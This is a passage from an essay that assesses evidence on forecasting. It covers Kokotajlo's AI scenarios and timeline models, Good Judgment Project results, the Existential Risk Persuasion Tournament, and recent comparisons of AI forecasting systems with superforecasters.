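Kokotajlo wrote that he loved reference classes and that every practice on both lists was appropriate in some situations, but he wanted people to name the one they were using. After a comment from Yudkowsky, he added that a proper reference class needs a fairly large sample and close similarity, and that anything less is an analogy. His change of mind was therefore mostly about the term "outside view", though it narrowed what his 2019 advice could justify. The advice to "use the outside view far more" is reasonable where good reference classes exist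 but gives little help elsewhere.

One reviewer on LessWrong praised the post's examples but rejected its conclusion. The reviewer had found the broad distinction very useful and thought many of the listed practices were valid uses of "outside view". The reviewer argued that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", yet nobody proposes giving up those words, and that to "taboo" a word originally meant avoiding it temporarily to recall what it was for, not dropping it permanently. The reviewer also remembered the slogan "taboo the outside view" making conversations worse, and suggested that people ask each other what they mean.

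Kokotajlo called this milder version very sensible but stood by his own. Other people had told him the slogan helped, and he suggested a poll as the ideal way to settle the matter. He didn't deny that something might connect the practices on his list, but he argued that nobody had good evidence that the connection made them reliable.

A second reviewer had kept using both terms to distinguish looking at patterns from looking at mechanisms. This reviewer did not take "outside" to mean better, or to mean that science supports the argument. That largely answers Kokotajlo's complaint, since using the label this way gives an argument no special authority. But it works only if listeners understand the label the same way, and in Kokotajlo's experience they often didn't. The narrow meaning is the safe one for anyone citing GJP, because the box its volunteers ticked was only about comparison classes.

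### From storytelling to scenarios

In 2019 Kokotajlo had also judged storytelling "unpromising" by itself. By storytelling he meant imagining a detailed future, adjusting it until it seems plausible, and giving it a probability to match. Superforecasters don't work this way, according to Tetlock, and people give vivid stories too much probability. Kokotajlo had caught himself doing this on Metaculus, a forecasting site, where his answers to a series of questions about causes of human extinction were on course to add up to more than 100%. Tetlock did think stories were useful for challenging other stories.

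Kokotajlo's best-known forecasts since then have been detailed stories. He published the scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021. Four years later, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described it as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period. That favorable judgment came from a co-author of his next scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The team wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time up to an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on trend extrapolations, wargames and comments from experts. They considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

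The team writes down a concrete course of events, later measures how fast the world is moving along it, and adjusts the rest of the forecast. This differs somewhat from the storytelling Kokotajlo had criticised, because the team doesn't rely on how plausible the story feels. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the story takes about 18 months. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

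The 65% figure is rough, because the forecasters graded themselves and the average rises to 75% if each prediction counts equally instead of each category. Results also varied widely between categories. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, while the best score on a standard programming test was 74.5% in mid-2025 against a predicted 85%. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that AI was speeding up AI research only 17% as much as the scenario had predicted, and that the 65% came mainly from benchmarks and data centres. In reply, the project's side pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction.

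For dates, the team relies more on quantitative models. The first version of its AI Futures Model extrapolated the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the research group METR, to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead) moved Kokotajlo's median for that point from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) conceded that nobody knew what task length the milestone required, and added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

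The November version, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), presents several simple models, most of them extrapolations, alongside the main model. The team restricted the main model to runs that match METR's latest estimates of how much AI is accelerating AI progress. Most of the results fall in 2027 and the latest in mid-2028. All the authors now expect that in 2027 a company would choose AI researchers over the best human ones, unless developers deliberately slow down.

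The update also records a large forecasting error. It infers from METR's figures that AI has been progressing 1.7 times as fast as it used to. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. On GJP's scale, a 4% forecast of something that happens scores 1.84, close to the worst possible score of 2. One bad score is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill, but it is a reason to doubt that the model's ranges were wide enough.

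The November methods are trend extrapolations and causal models, which the team weighs against each other. None of them counts how often similar events happened in the past. Kokotajlo has kept the last step of his 2019 recipe, combining several approaches, but has largely dropped the base rate, which was supposed to come first. This is consistent with his view that some AI questions have no good reference class, but it means GJP's evidence for comparison classes gives his current forecasts no support. Later in November, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Anyone will be able to check that forecast within 13 months.

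## Whether the findings carry over to long-range and AI questions

GJP's volunteers forecast elections, treaties and border clashes, usually a few months ahead. AI Impacts wanted to know about AI systems that nobody had built and that might be decades away. The tournament's lessons can help there only if the habits that improved the volunteers' forecasts also work for questions about AI and over decades.

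### Kokotajlo's argument

In his blog post for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo gave two reasons to think the lessons carry over. First, the practices look like "general truth-finding skills" rather than tricks that only work in geopolitics or at short range. Second, people who were accurate on some geopolitical questions tended to be accurate on others, even though the questions vary a lot. He concluded that people forecasting AI should do their best to imitate the practices.

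The evidence that accuracy carries over from one kind of question to another comes from Mellers, Stone and colleagues. They grouped the tournament's questions by answer format, by region and by how long each stayed open, then scored every forecaster on each group. The scores correlated positively, so someone who did well on questions about the eurozone usually did well on questions about China too. In a factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables behind many correlated ones, a single factor accounted for much of the variation.

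However, even the "long" questions in this analysis lasted no more than 418 days. Most GJP forecasts looked one to six months ahead, as Luke Muehlhauser notes in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). The single factor could also be partly diligence. Daily scoring rewarded frequent updating in every region and format, so someone who read the news each morning would have looked skilled at everything. Frequent updating helps much less when someone has to decide now what to believe about 2050.

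Kokotajlo wrote that the research "does not directly tell us anything" about how predictable AI is, or about how well reference classes work for it. The superforecaster he consulted guessed that the falling price of computer hardware would be fairly easy to predict and the appearance of new technologies very difficult.

On AI Impacts' reference page, Kokotajlo fell back on the hope of getting 300 days' warning of an AI milestone instead of 100. This fallback drops the claim about decades but still depends on skill in forecasting geopolitics carrying over to AI. He warned that the 300-day result might not hold for other kinds of question, since information about the weather goes stale in days while information about the climate lasts for decades.

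The fallback also treats accuracy as if it were warning time, but a forecaster can be more accurate at 300 days than others are at 100 without predicting any particular event 200 days sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 milestones a 5% chance and one of them happens. Her average Brier score is 0.095, better than that of the best superforecaster in GJP's second year, yet she gave no useful warning of the milestone that happened.

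GJP's unpublished fourth-year report, which Open Philanthropy cites, is more encouraging about forecasting further ahead. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and roughly as well as they did at 125 days. Muehlhauser thought this was at least compatible with accuracy declining slowly over longer periods. But only questions that stayed open for over a year can contribute to the 375-day figure, so it may rest on few questions.

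For questions that are distant or vague, Tetlock proposed "Bayesian question clustering", which means forecasting a set of nearer, more precise questions that bear on the one that matters. Suppose someone in 2022 gave a 60% chance of advanced AI by 2040 if an AI won gold at the mathematics Olympiad by 2025, and 20% if none did. If she also thought gold was 25% likely, her overall estimate was

0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%.

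If an AI won gold, she would move to 60%. The Olympiad result tests her 25%, but nothing tests the 60% or the 20% until 2040. Clustering therefore works only as well as people can judge what nearer events imply about later ones.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

An alternative to waiting is to score long-range forecasts that people made decades ago. Muehlhauser tried this with forecasts of at least ten years and learned little. Many were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected automation to have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which could be read to include a chess program or to exclude everything that existed that year. Others were precise, but reliable data to check them no longer existed. Forecasters rarely attached probabilities, so nobody can tell whether someone who was right half the time was overconfident. There was also usually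 no simple forecasting method to compare the predictions with, so it is hard to know whether they were difficult.

Even a good track record would have been hard to interpret, because forecasters often had little reason to try to be accurate and hardly any exercise was designed to show which methods helped. Muehlhauser also doubted that past exercises resembled the forecasts his organisation makes. The new study of old forecasts that he commissioned also had problems. It counted a 1975 prediction about the antennas at deep-space stations in 1985 as 13 years wrong, because the predicted arrangement had already existed in 1972.

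Muehlhauser thought Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* came closer than most studies to a fair test of long-range forecasting. Kokotajlo quotes a passage from *Superforecasting* in which Tetlock wrote that nobody had shown an ability to predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". Tetlock added that experts' accuracy in his earlier study "declined toward chance five years out".

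Experts were somewhat less accurate on longer forecasts. For forecasts of one or two years, their probabilities differed from actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average. For longer forecasts, mostly three to five years, the gap was about 16 points. Their forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes at the shorter range and 13% at the longer range.

In their later paper on long-range forecasts, Tetlock and colleagues write that the earlier study did not show "the futility of forecasting beyond 3 or 5 years", and that it had no data that directly addressed the question. This doesn't strictly contradict the book, because the book reported a lack of evidence that long-range forecasting works, while the paper points out that there was also no evidence that it fails. But someone who read only the book would be much more pessimistic, and in 2019 Kokotajlo had only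 the book's version.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock and colleagues also had some new evidence, from forecasts whose periods had all ended by 2022. Tetlock had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to estimate the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The table gives Brier scores averaged across the three periods, on a scale from 0 to 1, so doubling them makes them comparable with GJP's.

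| Topic | Experts on the topic | Others | Cases with a change within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 | 12% |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 23% |

On proliferation, the experts' average score worsened from about 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25. Someone who gave every country a zero chance would have scored about 0.12 at 25 years, so the experts clearly had some relevant knowledge. On borders, the small difference between experts and others was not statistically significant, and errors grew with time 2.5 times as fast as they did on proliferation.

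The proliferation data are a small base for a claim about long-range forecasting. Only 15 of the 47 sets of answers came from people classed as experts on the topic. The positive outcomes came from three countries: India and Pakistan, which tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea, which did so in 2006. Participants spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-changing topics to give forecasters a fair chance, and they accept that sceptics can object.

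The study still shows that events decades away are sometimes predictable. It doesn't test whether GJP's training or teams help at that range, since its forecasters had neither. Combining forecasts helped most at 25 years, where a simple average did slightly better than a more complex method that had done best at 5 and 10 years. That supports aggregating forecasts on distant questions, but not extremizing them as GJP did.

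Tetlock and colleagues suggest that proliferation was easier to forecast than secession because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while social scientists have no comparable theory of secession. AI is somewhere in between. Forecasters can measure its inputs, such as chips and spending, much as they can track centrifuges. But nobody can specify what advanced AI requires in the way that people in 1997 could say roughly what a bomb required.

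### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, ran the first large test of superforecasters on AI, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, and could earn money for persuading others as well as for accuracy. The Institute counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* (2023) reverses the two numbers, probably by mistake.

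By mid-2025, 38 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports how much probability each group had given to what AI later achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
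| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off on all four results. How much this counts against superforecasters depends on how closely the results are related. Suppose each figure is the chance a group gave to a result at least that good. If the four results were independent, multiplying the figures would give about 1 in 32,000 for superforecasters and 1 in 500 for experts, so the evidence would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. If all four had a single cause, only the least likely result would count as evidence, and the ratio would be 8.6% to 2.3%, or less than 4 to 1.

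The truth is probably closer to the lower figure. The same advances in large language models drove all four results, and three of the four measure mathematics or exam performance. The XPT is better evidence that superforecasters misjudged one important trend than that they are generally poor at forecasting AI. They also had trouble forecasting hardware, which Kokotajlo's superforecaster had expected to be easy. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the estimated amount of computing a dollar buys was already outside the superforecasters' 90% range in 2023.

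Superforecasters did better than experts on green technology, though both groups were too optimistic. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. Superforecasters were also closer on how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. They expected less change than experts did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts less accurate for AI but more accurate for climate technology.

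Across all 38 questions, superforecasters, who were chosen mainly for their record in geopolitics, were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. That supports Kokotajlo's claim of a general skill. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But parity across all subjects is weak evidence about accuracy on AI questions in particular. The first item on Kokotajlo's list was past performance "in the same broad domain", so he did not claim that a record in geopolitics would be enough.

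Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The result is consistent with Tetlock's earlier finding that experts did worse than simple algorithms. It supports extending trends as a starting point, but it doesn't show that this is enough when a trend changes.

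Combining forecasts again improved accuracy. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, though it still didn't beat trend extrapolation. Of the practices Kokotajlo recommended, aggregation has the best evidence of working outside geopolitics. However, it removes errors that differ from person to person, and most forecasters made the same error about AI by expecting slow progress, so the median forecast had that error too.

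The XPT also tested GJP's methods only in part. Participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, whereas GJP's forecasters could revise their answers until a question closed. The tournament therefore tested forecasts made two or three years ahead and not updated afterwards, which provides little evidence about Kokotajlo's 300-day figure. Teamwork was also weaker. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), recalled that feedback often took more than a week and that teammates were "mostly anonymous usernames".

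### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The XPT's participants disagreed widely about the distant future. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median domain expert put it at 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute compared these long-run views with accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and found correlations all close to zero, so short-range accuracy gave little reason to favor one view over another.

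So a good short-run record gives no reason yet to side with either the worried or the unworried forecasters. Short-run accuracy may still predict long-run accuracy, but nobody can test this yet because forecasts for 2100 can't be scored. The measure of short-run accuracy is also rough, since it rests on only 38 questions, most of them not about AI, so a real connection could be hard to see.

A related finding is a bigger problem for question clustering. Participants who were most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 nearer-term indicators. They disagreed mostly about what those indicators would lead to, which near-term results don't test. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. They also acknowledge limits on how well even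 skilled forecasters can anticipate unprecedented events.

Very small probabilities are a further problem. GJP's organisers apparently avoided questions with near-certain answers, so its data provide little evidence on whether a forecaster can tell 0.4% from 3%. In a public survey that accompanied the XPT, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. Superforecasters are probably less sensitive to wording, but it is unclear by how much.

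Low estimates of catastrophe also score well as long as the catastrophe doesn't happen. In Tetlock's 1997 group, proliferation experts gave nuclear war within ten years a 5% chance on average, against 13% for the others, so they scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that a nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, with experts scoring 0.85 and the others a better 0.73. The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

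### Newer evidence from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys forecasters repeatedly instead of collecting their answers only once. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a series of monthly surveys on AI's abilities, adoption and effects. The survey reported in *Wave 2* (2025) covered science and medicine, and 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part. The eighth survey, published in June 2026 as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, was the first to repeat a question from the opening survey of summer 2025. It also covered the arrival of artificial general intelligence and near-term progress on METR's measure of task length.

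This design fixes a weakness of the XPT. Researchers can see who revises their views of AI and, once the near-term questions resolve, whether frequent updaters are more accurate, as they were in GJP. However, researchers can't yet tell whether a revised date for artificial general intelligence is more accurate than the one it replaced.

ForecastBench, which the institute runs, scores AI systems and people on predicting events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't leak into an AI's training data. In its fifth LEAP survey, in February 2026, the institute asked superforecasters when AI would overtake them on ForecastBench, which implies that they were still ahead. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment disputes that its forecasters were "bullish" about AI and says the full report is more nuanced than the institute's summary. Good Judgment sells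 superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in how they compare with AI.

*FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) also reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the best AI bots on 99 shared questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. The gap had not steadily narrowed in earlier rounds. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that the bots trailed by 11 points on Metaculus's scale in the third quarter of 2024, 9 in the next quarter, and then 18 and 20 in the first half of 2025. Its authors distrust papers that claim parity based on questions whose answers were already known, because information about the outcome can reach the bots. Developers have released stronger models since the spring, so the bots may have caught up by now.

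ForecastBench is only about two years old, so every forecast it has scored was short-range. If an AI system overtakes superforecasters on the benchmark, it will still be unclear how well the system forecasts over longer periods. Kokotajlo faced the same problem in 2019 with the Good Judgment Project's evidence on human forecasters.
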